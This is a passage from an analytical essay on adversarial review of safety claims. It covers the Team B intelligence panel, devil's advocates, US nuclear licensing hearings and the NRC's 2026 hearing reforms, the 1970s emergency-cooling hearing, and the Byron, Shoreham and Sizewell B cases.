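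With the records largely declassified, Garthoff judges that virtually all of this panel's criticisms were wrong, and that its specific corrections always exaggerated the danger. It expected 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, and there were 235. It predicted a mobile missile defence system that never appeared. It saw a relentless buildup when Soviet leaders had just slowed military spending, as analysts later learned. It also treated the lack of intelligence on a new Soviet method of detecting submarines as a sign of a hidden threat.

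Garthoff leaves the two technical panels out of this verdict, and Team B still has defenders. Introducing excerpts from the report, the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the analytical faults the report described persist in American intelligence. One was "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that Soviet leaders thought as American leaders would. An internal CIA assessment, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, calls the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but accepts that analysts put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. Team B's criticism of the reasoning behind the estimates was thus better founded than the forecasts it offered to rebut their conclusions.

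The A-B Team procedure had faults that were visible before anyone knew which side was right. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability and Objectives* (1978) took no position on the Soviet Union. It found that the technical panels had a real exchange with the government's analysts and contributed constructively, but that there was little give and take on Soviet objectives. The committee thought the choice of members had settled the outcome in advance, and it criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious opponents. Somebody also leaked a garbled version to the press. The committee wanted future panels to include a broader range of views.

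Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed with that criticism. He argued that it made sense to choose people who doubted past estimates if the purpose was to find out why those estimates had gone wrong. He added that whoever disliked a panel's findings would always call it biased. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody could judge the quality of the competing arguments without asking which was correct.

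Moynihan is right about a panel whose job is to find doubts. Choosing members from one side is a much bigger problem when the panel also offers a replacement estimate, because someone hostile to that estimate should then review it, just as the panel reviewed the original. Wallop's objection is harder to answer, since the truth about Soviet plans took years to emerge. According to Garthoff, Team B had little direct effect on later estimates, and those that moved towards its views on particular weapons did so because of new evidence.

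### Useful and ritual challengers

When a challenger objects only because the procedure requires it, the people in charge can note the objection and carry on. Nemeth's work suggests choosing someone who already has doubts, but an organisation that is confident in its product may have few such people and may not want to promote them. Outsiders can supply real disagreement, but they may arrive with a fixed conclusion, as Team B did. Choosing several challengers who disagree with one another would reduce that risk, as would giving the original authors time to answer.

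Challengers also need to be free to report that they found no flaws. If an internal group, such as Anthropic's stress-testing team, had to object to every safety argument, management would learn little from its objections. Its objections carry more weight if it sometimes reports that it tried hard to refute an argument and failed. But a timid reviewer can also use this freedom to pass every argument. Asking what the reviewer tried, and what result would have changed the verdict, helps distinguish a rigorous review from a timid one.

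The technical panels of 1976 worked on questions where both sides could argue from measurements. Safety arguments contain many such questions, and for these the experiments on sincerity may matter less. If a challenger finds a cracked weld in the footbridge, the builder can inspect it whether the challenger was sincere or playing a part. Sincerity should matter more for judgments that nobody can check as directly, such as whether an AI model under oversight resembles a human employee under oversight.

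Nemeth gave her dissenters and her devil's advocates the same script to isolate the effect of the role. Her experiments therefore can't show which group would find better objections, and finding objections is most of a safety reviewer's work. She also counted solutions to a management problem, where more are usually welcome. A safety review has to find the serious problems, so twenty new doubts about a bridge are of little use if they miss the risk that the deck may sway.

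Business strategy problems also have no known correct answer, so researchers have to rate recommendations without knowing how they would have turned out. They can't easily test for a rare, hidden flaw that takes months and specialist knowledge to find. Their participants, even the 201 employees and managers, had no product to launch and no investors to satisfy. A developer's staff may have much stronger reasons to dismiss a critic, but they may also take more care because an error could kill people. A more direct experiment would plant known flaws in realistic safety cases, give assigned critics, sincere doubters and ordinary checkers equal time and access, and record which flaws each group found and which ones the developers agreed to fix.

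## How can an outsider contest a nuclear reactor licence?

In the United States, a person who objects to a planned nuclear reactor can sometimes make the company behind it answer before a panel of judges, whereas the head of Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit could send warnings that his superiors did not have to answer. The objector's right comes from section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, must grant a hearing to anyone who asks for one and whose interests a licensing decision may affect. Under the Act, the NRC also "shall admit any such person as a party", as quoted in Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue*.

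The NRC's rules narrow this right considerably. A petitioner has to show standing and submit at least one acceptable contention, meaning a specific and supported objection to the application. The deadline is traditionally 60 days from the NRC's notice.

### Who may object

Standing is a personal stake in the outcome. Licensing boards broadly follow the federal courts, which ask whether the decision could cause the petitioner a concrete injury and whether a ruling could prevent it. For a new reactor, boards usually presume that anyone living within about 50 miles has standing, because a serious accident could affect them. An environmental group can rely on a member who lives nearby and authorises it to represent them.

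These rules favour people who live near a plant over experts who don't. A retired engineer in Oregon who finds a flaw in the design of a plant in Georgia usually can't contest the licence in her own name, though she can testify for a group that has a member living near the plant.

### What counts as an objection

Section 2.309(f)(1) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists the six requirements for a contention. In an invented example, a company applies to build a reactor beside a river, some way downstream of an old dam, and a neighbour files this contention: "The plant would not be safe in a flood, and climate change is making floods worse." A board would reject the contention under these requirements, though she may well be right.

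Suppose she files this instead: "Section 2.4 of the safety report understates the highest flood at the site because it assumes the upstream dam would hold. The report puts the highest water at 6.0 metres and the emergency generators at 6.5 metres. The attached calculation by a hydrologist shows that if the dam failed during extreme rain, the water would reach 7.2 metres."

| Requirement | Vague version | Specific version |
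|---|---|---|
| A specific statement of the issue | Fails: it names no particular flood or equipment | Passes: the height of the water if the dam fails |
| A brief explanation of the basis | Weak: floods are getting worse | Passes: extreme rain could bring down the dam |
| An issue within the scope of the case | Probably passes: it concerns this plant | Passes: it concerns this site and this application |
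| An issue material to a finding the NRC must make | Unclear: it links floods to no finding | Passes: safety equipment has to withstand floods, and these generators would be under water |
| Supporting facts or expert opinion, with sources | Fails: it offers none | Passes: the hydrologist's calculation |
| A genuine dispute with the application | Fails: it never mentions the application | Passes: it disputes the 6.0 metres in section 2.4 and gives a reason |

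A contention has to meet all six requirements. At this stage the board decides only whether there is a real dispute worth hearing, not whether the hydrologist is right. If the board admits the contention, the company carries the burden of proof, so the neighbour doesn't have to prove that the plant will flood. In safety-case terms, she has raised a defeater against one claim, and the company has to answer it.

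The scope requirement also excludes most challenges to the NRC's regulations. If the neighbour argued that the plant met the flood rules but that the rules were too weak, the board would normally refuse to hear the argument, and she would have to ask the NRC to change the rules. This is a serious limit, because a mistaken assumption in the regulations is very hard to contest in a hearing on one plant.

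According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a rule the NRC finalised in the autumn of 2026 keeps the basic standard but also makes petitioners identify the legal requirement behind each contention and state whether they are alleging inadequacy or omission. The neighbour is alleging inadequacy, because the safety report considers the dam but, in her view, gets it wrong. If the report had never mentioned the dam, she would be alleging an omission. The company could then fix this by adding an analysis, and she would need a new contention to argue that the analysis was poor.

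These hurdles keep out many petitioners, but far from all. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investors' newsletter, reports that the NRC expects about 15 cases a year to draw hearing requests. The NRC expects to grant requests in about 60% of these cases, and it expects about a third to reach a hearing on the evidence.

### Before the licensing board

Once the NRC grants a petition to oppose a licence application, the case counts as a contested proceeding under federal regulations (eCFR), and the petitioner becomes an intervenor with the rights of a party. A case also counts as contested if the NRC's staff and the applicant disagree about the licence.

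An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board normally hears the case. It usually has three members: a lawyer, who presides, and two scientists or engineers. They are independent of the applicant and of the NRC staff who review the application, but the commissioners who head the agency can overturn their decisions. The staff usually take part in the hearing and defend their own position.

Each side then has to disclose documents relevant to the admitted contentions and name its expert witnesses. The neighbour might now receive the company's internal studies of the dam, which could have helped her write her contention. Intervenors have to get their contentions admitted using the published application and whatever else they can find or pay for.

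In most cases, the parties submit written testimony and exhibits. The judges question the witnesses, though the parties can suggest questions. A party may cross-examine a witness only if the board decides that cross-examination is necessary for an adequate record. Fuller trial procedures, including depositions (sworn questioning before the hearing), are available for a few kinds of dispute, such as whether an eyewitness to a past event is telling the truth.

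The board then issues an initial decision. In the flood case, it might accept the 6.0 metres or find that the company has not justified the figure. If it found the figure unjustified, the company would have to improve its analysis or raise the generators. The losing side can ask the Commission to review the decision, and then go to a federal appeals court. An appeal doesn't normally delay the licence, because a board's decision takes effect immediately by default, according to the NRC's proposed rule, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026).

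In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in June 2025 that only parties to the NRC's proceeding can later challenge the licence in court. The dispute concerned a private store for nuclear waste. Mondaq reports that the Court held it was not enough to have sent comments and letters, or to have sought admission as a party and been refused. A petitioner can still ask a court to review the refusal, as some of these challengers had done without success. But someone who never offers an acceptable contention can't contest the licence before the board or in court.

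### The narrowing of 1989 and 2004

Before 1989, petitioners had to state the basis of a contention with reasonable specificity, but did not have to support it with facts or expert opinion. In 1989 the NRC began requiring that support and tightened the test for a genuine dispute. In a 1999 ruling on the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the Commission explained that boards had been admitting contentions based on little more than speculation.

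The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the 1989 rule in court, objecting in part that intervenors would have to make their case before the NRC's staff had published their reviews. In 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule as written, but left room for a later challenge if the NRC used it to exclude a material issue. The same court had ruled in 1984 that the NRC could not exclude the results of emergency drills from its hearings when it relied on them in licensing. The NRC could therefore require objections to be better supported, but could not exclude a whole subject that was relevant to the licence.

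In 2004 the NRC made an informal procedure the usual one after admission. Reactor cases had generally used trial-type procedures, in which parties could demand documents, take depositions and cross-examine witnesses. The new rule also required petitioners to file their contentions with the initial hearing request, when previously they had more time. The NRC's stated purpose, in *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004), was to fit procedures to different kinds of case and make better use of everyone's limited resources.

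Citizens Awareness Network, an anti-nuclear group from New England, and others argued that federal law entitled them to a more trial-like hearing than the new rules provided. The federal appeals court in Boston disagreed in December 2004, reasoning that the law guarantees only as much cross-examination as a full and true disclosure of the facts requires, and that the new rules still allowed that. The court warned that its ruling would not protect the rules from challenge if the NRC applied them more harshly than it had promised.

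Whether the 1989 threshold is fair depends on whether the evidence of a flaw is public. Anyone can see an old dam on a map, and it seems reasonable to expect a petitioner who mentions it to provide a calculation. But if the only evidence is an engineer's memo in the company's files, no outsider can cite it in time, so the board has to reject the contention that would have brought the memo to light.

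Losing cross-examination probably matters less in a dispute about hydrology, where a judge trained in engineering may ask better questions than the neighbour's lawyer. It matters more if the dispute is over whether the company knew about the dam and left it out. The 2004 rule partly accounts for this by keeping the fuller procedures for disputes that depend on a party's motive or intent.

### The 2026 rule

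The next reform came from pressure to license reactors faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC 25 months to decide on certain applications that use approved designs. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 demanded a decision within 18 months on any new reactor and within a year on the continued operation of an existing one. Hearings did not fit these limits because they generally waited until the NRC's staff had finished their review, and the NRC's model schedule then allowed about nine months from the start of the evidence stage to a decision. Gayed quotes the NRC as saying that this stage took substantially longer on average.

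On 3 March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to finish most contested cases within about 8 to 14 months. Evidentiary hearings would start as soon as practicable after a licensing board admitted a contention (a specific objection to the application), and petitioners would have to argue more of the substance of their case in their first filing. Boards would also rule separately on standing and on contentions, a change that the law firm Pillsbury described as an attempt to save effort.

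The proposal would also make it harder to raise new objections, called contentions, late in a case. Intervenors often file these when an applicant changes its application or new information appears. The schedule left time for two full, consecutive rounds of contentions. After a fixed date, a new contention would also have to meet the standards for reopening a closed record, which generally require a significant safety or environmental issue and evidence likely to have changed the result. A late contention would not count as pending until the board found good cause for its lateness, so that nobody could delay a licence simply by filing one.

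The final rule appeared on 3 November 2026 and applies to cases that the NRC announces from 3 December. The NRC dropped the separate rulings on standing and the requirement to argue the merits before admission. After receiving public comments, it also dropped a plan to stop non-lawyers from representing organisations, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). It kept the earlier hearings, the deadlines and the stricter treatment of late filings.

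Cases now follow one of three tracks. Standard cases include new reactors that do not use an approved design. Focused cases include licence renewals and reactors with a certified design. Expedited cases include small increases in a plant's power. According to National Law Review, the NRC expects standard and focused cases to finish within about 11 to 13.5 months and expedited cases in under six months.

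Each hearing notice must give a "Standard Hearing Completion Date". According to Gayed, this date falls 262 days after the notice in a standard case. Petitioners have 60 days to request a hearing. The board has 35 days after the last written reply to rule on the request, then 135 days to hear the evidence and decide. The remaining 32 days are for the other parties' answers and the petitioner's reply. Boards can extend their own deadlines only in extraordinary circumstances.

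On this timetable, the board would decide the hypothetical flood case in about nine months, possibly long before the NRC's staff finished reviewing the reactor. If the staff found a second weakness in the dam on day 300, the neighbour could raise it only by meeting the standards for reopening the record.

In support of the reform, Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) argues that the old hearings sometimes led to long litigation over issues with little effect on health, safety or the environment. How far that is true depends on what particular hearings changed. NRC chairman Ho Nieh says in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) that the rule preserves public participation while making hearings more efficient. The agency also points out that applicants must still meet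 the same safety standards.

The financial savings are modest. The NRC estimates that applicants, petitioners and the agency itself would together spend $46.5 million a year on contested cases instead of $59.9 million. An applicant's work on each case would fall from 3,925 hours to 3,025. Gayed thinks the time saved is worth much more to the industry than the money.

The NRC received 33 distinct comment submissions on the proposal. Gayed reads the agency's concessions as an effort to write a rule that could survive a lawsuit, since they weaken the argument that it was shutting petitioners out. The remaining objection is that intervenors have less information to use. Under the old sequence, they could study the staff's finished review before the hearing and use its weaknesses as evidence. The final rule also ends the staff's duty to compile a hearing file and generally exempts internal text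 and voice messages from disclosure. A hearing can wait if the staff are not yet ready to take a position on the contention, but that position would give intervenors much less than a finished review of the reactor.

An early hearing could also help an intervenor. Moving generators costs a company less while they exist only in the plans, and a board may find it easier to demand a change in month nine than when everything else is ready. To benefit, the intervenor has to find the flaw early and pay for the experts needed to do so. The rule is too new for completed cases to show which effect is larger.

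### Hearings without an opponent

The Atomic Energy Act also requires a hearing on every application for a permit to build a reactor, even if nobody objects. Lawyers call these hearings "mandatory" or "uncontested", and the 2026 rule on contested cases does not cover them.

The NRC used to question its own staff in a mandatory hearing. The hearing came near the end of licensing, and the Commission used it to verify that the staff's review was adequate, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). Under a 2022 arrangement, the commissioners themselves were to preside over the first construction permit hearing for each advanced reactor design and leave later ones to a licensing board, according to the same firm's *NRC Announces Presiding Officer Framework for New Reactor Construction Permit 'Mandatory' Hearings*. Nobody had the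 job of arguing that the reactor was unsafe, so the hearing was closer to a check than a challenge, but the staff did have to defend their work to people who had not written it.

The NRC's rule *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), in force since 15 May, removed regulations that had called for specific environmental findings. A policy statement in June then passed the job of holding mandatory hearings from the Commission to its executive director for operations, who can delegate it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026), the hearings now resemble public meetings, and the NRC should hold them as near the proposed site as possible but generally not on the applicant's property.

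Morgan Lewis describes the new policy as emphasising early public participation. Three Mile Island Alert, a group that monitors nuclear power in Pennsylvania, objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* that the hearing now takes place 30 days after the NRC accepts an application for review. There is no safety or environmental review to examine by then. The group adds that a staff member runs the meeting, and that the meeting produces no findings and is not binding.

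Both descriptions can be right. Neighbours may well prefer to speak while the staff can still look into what they raise, but a meeting held before the review cannot test the review's quality. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the NRC has also moved to narrow the work of its reactor advisory committee, so the committee may check fewer of the staff's conclusions. A bill in Congress, the Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act, would abolish the requirement for uncontested hearings, according to Exchange Monitor (2026). Even without the bill, a reactor that attracts no acceptable contention can now get its permit without any hearing at which the staff have to defend their finished review.

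## Did contested nuclear hearings make reactors safer?

The strongest evidence that contested hearings can improve reactor safety comes from a national hearing in 1972 and 1973 on emergency core cooling. Outsiders questioned officials of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, and brought out doubts that the government's own scientists had been unable to get taken seriously. The AEC then tightened its limits. Other cases are harder to judge, because a licence can take years for reasons unrelated to a hearing, and a company can fix a fault without anyone recording why.

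### What emergency cooling has to prevent

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down because the radioactive products in its fuel keep decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the emergency system has to flood the core again within a minute or so, or the fuel will begin to melt within minutes.

The fuel sits inside tens of thousands of thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding. In very hot steam, the alloy takes up oxygen and becomes brittle. The sudden cooling when the emergency water arrives can then shatter a tube, and the fragments can block the water's path. The water therefore has to arrive well before anything melts.

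In late 1970 the AEC's testing station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor with a broken pipe. The escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the break. The model was too crude to show that emergency cooling would fail in a real reactor, but the computer programs relied on to show that it would work had predicted a different result. In safety-case terms, the tests undercut the claim that emergency cooling would work but did not rebut it.

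In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria that allowed a calculated peak cladding temperature of up to 2,300°F. Every reactor then running or awaiting a licence could meet them, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a book chapter written soon after the hearing and sympathetic to the challengers.

The main challengers came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at MIT in 1969. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, did the technical analysis, and Dan Ford, a recent economics graduate, did much of the questioning. They had intervened against the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, and other groups were raising the same issue elsewhere. To avoid arguing the issue reactor by reactor, the AEC moved it to one national hearing, where the groups worked together.

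### The laboratory staff's doubts

The intervenors argued that the interim criteria lacked adequate experimental support. The AEC's calculations assumed that the core would keep its shape during an accident. In experiments at the AEC's own Oak Ridge National Laboratory, fuel rods had swelled, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted peak. The AEC had cut off funding for those experiments in the same month it issued the criteria.

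The intervenors had no power to subpoena documents or witnesses, but they saw many documents. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) put the disclosures at far more than 50,000 pages and described the release of privileged internal memos as discretionary. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, however, says the AEC released most of the documents after the intervenors threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. The intervenors also received other papers in unmarked envelopes.

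In one memo, written four weeks before the AEC issued the criteria, Morris Rosen and his deputy, Robert Colmar, told the AEC's task force that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance confidently enough to support licensing. Rosen headed the branch that assessed system performance. The AEC moved him to an advisory post in January 1972, the month the hearing began.

The intervenors' lawyer, Myron Cherry, asked whether any task force members present could not personally support the official testimony. Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that cooling systems that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown if one variable in the calculations were 20% lower. Other witnesses considered a difference of that size within the uncertainty of measurement. The head of the task force disagreed with Lauben, but conceded under questioning that Lauben understood the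 subject better than he did.

Philip Rittenhouse, a metallurgist at Oak Ridge, had submitted bland written testimony. In person he sharply criticised the criteria and said that many colleagues shared his concerns. When Cherry asked him to back this up, he read out 28 names. Curtis Haire, who managed reactor safety work in Idaho, testified that AEC officials had made his laboratory remove almost all discussion of what the failed cooling tests implied for real reactors. He later lost that job, though officially this was not a reprisal.

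Without oral questioning, the record would have contained Rittenhouse's bland statement but not his list. Kendall readily agreed that the Oak Ridge staff knew more about emergency cooling than he did. He said that he and Ford brought the freedom to speak about it. The challenge needed both their independence from the AEC and the information its employees had.

### How the AEC reached 2,200°F and 17%

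*The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces the final limits for a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) back through the hearing record. The most important evidence came from experiments at Oak Ridge, where researchers heated cladding tubes in steam, plunged them into water, cut them into rings and squeezed the rings until they broke.

Heating a tube in steam turns the surface of its wall into brittle oxide. The layer of metal beneath absorbs so much oxygen that it becomes brittle too. The remaining metal carries the load. If there is enough of it, the ring is ductile, meaning that it bends before it breaks.

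Six rings did not fit this pattern. The researchers had heated them to 2,400°F for only two minutes, and the load-bearing layer still made up more than 65% of the wall, yet all six broke without bending. They broke because the layer itself becomes brittle near room temperature once it holds more than about 0.7% oxygen by weight. The metal can absorb that much at 2,400°F but not at 2,200°F. A limit on total oxidation would therefore not prevent this kind of embrittlement in a short, very hot accident, and the AEC's staff proposed lowering the peak temperature limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F (1,204°C).

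A temperature limit alone would miss the opposite case, in which cladding stays somewhat cooler but oxidises for much longer. For this the staff looked for the point at which slowly squeezed rings lost their ductility at 275°F, roughly the temperature of the water as it refills the core. It came when the two brittle layers together reached about 44% of the original wall thickness. The staff converted this into a limit that was easier to apply, so that a reactor's calculations had to satisfy two conditions:

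$$T_{\text{peak}} \le 2{,}200^\circ\text{F} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\text{thickness of metal oxidised}}{\text{original wall thickness}} \le 0.17$$

The 17% limit equals about 0.11 mm of metal in a wall 0.635 mm thick. It is valid only when oxidation is calculated with the Baker-Just equation, as the AEC specified. Hache and Chung write that the limit would have been lower than 17% with a more realistic equation.

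Industry and government witnesses largely agreed on the oxidation limit but disputed how to test for brittleness. In some experiments, hot tubes survived being plunged into water even when heavily oxidised. The commissioners found this reassuring but would not base licences on it, because a real core might also put the tubes under stresses that nobody could calculate. They preferred to require metal that could still bend.

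On 28 December 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission essentially adopted its staff's proposals. Every reactor manufacturer except General Electric had asked it to weaken the interim criteria, so the hearing may also have helped to prevent that.

### Did the new limits matter?

Later experiments suggest that the lower temperature limit was justified. In tests at the Power Burst Facility, a research reactor, one fuel rod broke into pieces after exposure to the equivalent of about 1,262°C, close to the old limit of 2,300°F (1,260°C), although only about 12% of its cladding had oxidised. This is imperfect evidence about the old limit, because Hache and Chung think the rod's true peak temperature was probably higher, and steam had entered through a burst in the cladding. But in the reactor and impact tests they compared, no rod that stayed within both new limits broke.

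Cladding can take up hydrogen as well as oxygen, and Hache and Chung also found that above about 700 parts per million of hydrogen, the 17% limit does not seem to ensure that the cladding stays ductile. The hearing missed this problem, which apparently nobody understood in 1973. A hearing could bring out what the Oak Ridge staff knew, but cross-examination could not produce the results of an experiment that nobody had done.

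It is less certain that the intervenors caused the improvement. Oak Ridge scientists did the ring tests, and the Atomic Energy Commission staff noted that a combined limit on temperature and oxidation was already foreseen in the interim policy. The scientists and staff might have reached the same limits on their own. But officials had been cutting off experiments and editing reports, and the hearing forced them to answer the people whose work they had set aside. Without the hearing, the limits would probably have come later or been weaker.

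The hearings also affected research. In 1973 the AEC took responsibility for conventional reactor safety research away from the division that had edited the Idaho reports, though a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, also had much to do with that. According to a later NRC account, loss-of-coolant accidents received the most attention in its safety research, largely because of the hearings and the severity of such an accident, even though they were one of some 47 kinds of starting event that safety reports analysed. This could have left less attention for other events. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 did involve a loss of coolant, but through a stuck valve. The operators made it worse by cutting back the emergency cooling, a kind of mistake that stricter cladding limits do not address.

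Kendall called the changes largely "cosmetic" because the basic knowledge was still missing. The commissioners partly agreed. In a passage of their opinion quoted in an NRC document, they wrote that more experiments with zirconium cladding were needed.

The AEC licensed reactors without waiting for the hearing to end. In autumn 1972, it told local boards to disregard the cooling issue and go ahead with seventeen new plants. It also authorised the Pilgrim licence, which the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged in court. Judge McGowan recorded that the group alleged ten separate errors. Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) reports that, in another case, a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power because of the interim criteria.

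By April 1973 the hearing had taken 122 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The intervenors had used over 50 of those days to question other participants' witnesses. This was expensive for everyone involved. But the AEC kept licensing reactors during the hearing, so the hearing's length is a poor guide to how long it kept any reactor idle.

### Byron's inspectors

On 13 January 1984, after a challenge by intervenors, a licensing board denied Commonwealth Edison an operating licence for its Byron plant in Illinois, which was nearing completion. According to a 1984 NRC staff filing, the board had sided with the company on seven of the eight issues litigated. The eighth was quality assurance, the system of inspections meant to show that contractors had built the plant properly.

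The appeal board's later decision explains what had gone wrong. It is attached to an NRC lawyer's memo, Fitzgerald's *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)* (1985). In early 1982 an NRC team found weaknesses in how contractors assessed and certified their inspectors. The team saw no serious construction defects, but it could not look at everything, and an incompetent inspector might have passed bad work.

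The NRC had therefore found the problem before the hearing. The Rockford League of Women Voters, one of the intervenors, said in a statement recorded by the NRC that its lawyer had nevertheless brought out serious deficiencies that nobody would otherwise have litigated. Commonwealth Edison's *Applicant's Additional Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* shows that the board also reopened the record in June 1983 to hear about matters involving a former inspector for the electrical contractor. The intervenors probably contributed most by making the company resolve a known weakness before it could get a licence.

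Commonwealth Edison tried to resolve it by having properly certified people repeat the work that a sample of inspectors had done in their first 90 days. An inspector passed if the second inspection agreed with at least 95% of his decisions on objective matters, such as dimensions, and 90% of his visual judgments of welds. If he failed, the company examined his next 90 days of work, and if he failed again, it reinspected the rest of his work in that area and enlarged the sample.

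The licensing board had only a preliminary report on this programme when it refused the licence. In May 1984 the appeal board held that the licensing board had been right to withhold the licence while it doubted the inspectors' competence, but should have waited for the final results, which arrived in February. The appeal board ordered a further hearing.

At the three contractors this hearing examined, every sampled inspector passed on objective matters, but five fell short on welds in their first three months. Sargent & Lundy, the plant's architect-engineer, assessed the discrepancies the reinspections found and judged that none affected safety. The company repaired some of the work and left the rest as it was. The licensing board authorised the licence on 16 October, and the appeal board upheld that decision in December.

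The intervenors had undercut the claim that Byron was well built, and the company answered with evidence it had not had before, so the reversal does not show that the original objection was wrong. Some doubt remained because an inspector could misjudge one weld in ten and still pass, and the firm that judged the discrepancies had helped design the plant. The intervenors argued that the programme could not support conclusions about the quality of the work, and the licensing board agreed that its value for that purpose was limited.

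The record therefore shows only a modest physical benefit. In July 1984 the NRC raised its rating of Byron's quality assurance from Category 3 to Category 2, but the hearing may not have caused the improvement. The length of the delay is also uncertain. Nine months passed between the refusal and the authorisation, but only the months in which the plant was otherwise ready to run count as delay.

### Why a tally of wins misleads

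Intervenors did not stop a plant in either of these cases, though some of them wanted to. Kendall and Ford argued at the end of the cooling hearing that the AEC had no basis for licensing any water-cooled reactors. They failed to stop the licensing, but the rules for every such reactor became stricter.

Many improvements would not appear in any tally. In the invented case of the riverside reactor, whose neighbour feared that an upstream dam might fail, the company might hear that she had hired a hydrologist and raise its emergency generators by a metre before applying for a licence. She would then have nothing to contest, and there would be no record of her influence. Or the company might offer to build a flood wall if she withdrew her contention, and the board would never rule on it.

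Formal decisions also leave out a lot. *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), by Pillsbury, a law firm that represents applicants, notes that boards reject most proposed contentions and can resolve or narrow others before any hearing on the evidence. Full hearings therefore concentrate on disputes that neither side would give up, which may not be the ones that matter most for safety.

Even a rejected issue can have some effect. In 1981 the Commission ruled, in a case about the San Onofre plant in California, that its regulations did not require emergency plans to allow for an earthquake coinciding with a radioactive release. Boards then excluded the subject from individual cases. But the ruling also led the NRC's staff to study the question, and they advised that some planning for earthquakes might be appropriate in places like California. The NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances*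 (1984) records that in April 1984 the commissioners asked the parties in the Diablo Canyon case whether to consider the subject in that case.

A tally can also give intervenors too much credit. The NRC's own team found the problem at Byron, and a company may agree to a cheap change just to end a dispute. Comparing plants that faced hearings with plants that did not would help only a little, because opponents do not choose plants at random. A plant near a city or a geological fault is more likely to attract both intervenors and close attention from the regulator. Tracing one technical change back through the documents, as Hache and Chung did with the cladding limits, is more informative.

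### Whose delay?

Complaints about delay are old. Environmental Law Reporter (1981) predicted that two court rulings in favour of fuller public participation would worsen a "licensing logjam", but did not measure their effect. One ruling required the NRC to grant a requested hearing before changing a licence, in that case to let the operator of Three Mile Island release radioactive gas.

Measuring the delay caused by a hearing requires estimating when the plant would have started without it. If a hearing ends ten months after the planned opening date but construction finishes eight months late, the hearing has delayed the plant by two months, not ten. If construction finishes a year late, the hearing has caused no delay, although it may still have been expensive.

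The owners of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire waited nearly five years for final approval of their construction permits, but the hearings don't account for all of that time. The owners applied in March 1973, a board granted the permits in June 1976, and the Commission gave its final approval in January 1978. Environmental Law Reporter (1978) notes that the permits were suspended for part of that period because of decisions by the Environmental Protection Agency in a separate proceeding.

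Shoreham, on Long Island, is the usual example of a nuclear plant ruined by opposition. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that no evacuation plan could protect its residents, and refused to take part in emergency planning. According to the NRC, its commissioners and appeal boards issued four decisions in the legal fight over the plant in the second quarter of 1984 alone. The NRC granted a full-power licence in April 1989, but the owner had already agreed to give the plant up. The plant cost more than $5 billion and never entered commercial service.

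The hearings account for only part of that cost. Shoreham also had serious construction problems, and in 1983 the crankshaft of an emergency diesel generator broke during testing. The county's refusal to cooperate was a political decision as well as a legal argument, and it would have caused trouble under almost any licensing procedure. Keeping the plant from operating avoided the risk of a meltdown there, but Long Island still needed electricity, and other ways of producing it had their own risks. The outcome is poor evidence that challenge makes reactors safer, because the county was trying to stop the plant from operating rather than improve it.

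### Sizewell B

Britain used a public inquiry to examine Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor that the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, heard evidence on 340 days between January 1983 and March 1985. Objectors could question the Generating Board's witnesses about the plant's safety, whether the country needed it, and whether it made economic sense.

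Layfield could only recommend a decision to the government, whereas an American licensing board can rule. The nuclear inspectorate handled the site licence separately. But Layfield had expert assessors to advise him, and the inquiry had its own barrister, who could pursue a weak point that no objector had the knowledge or money to raise. At an American hearing, a flaw that no party notices may go unexamined.

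He recommended approval, and the government gave it in 1987. A tally would include this as another defeat for the objectors, but it would not show whether the Generating Board's engineers, knowing they would face months of hostile questions, had corrected anything before they gave evidence.

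## What do expert advisory committees add?

An advisory committee of outside experts looks for flaws whether or not anybody has objected, whereas intervenors can contest only the flaws they find and can afford to argue. The agency can usually decline to follow the committee's advice. The NRC has one such committee for reactors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, has many.

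### The reactor committee

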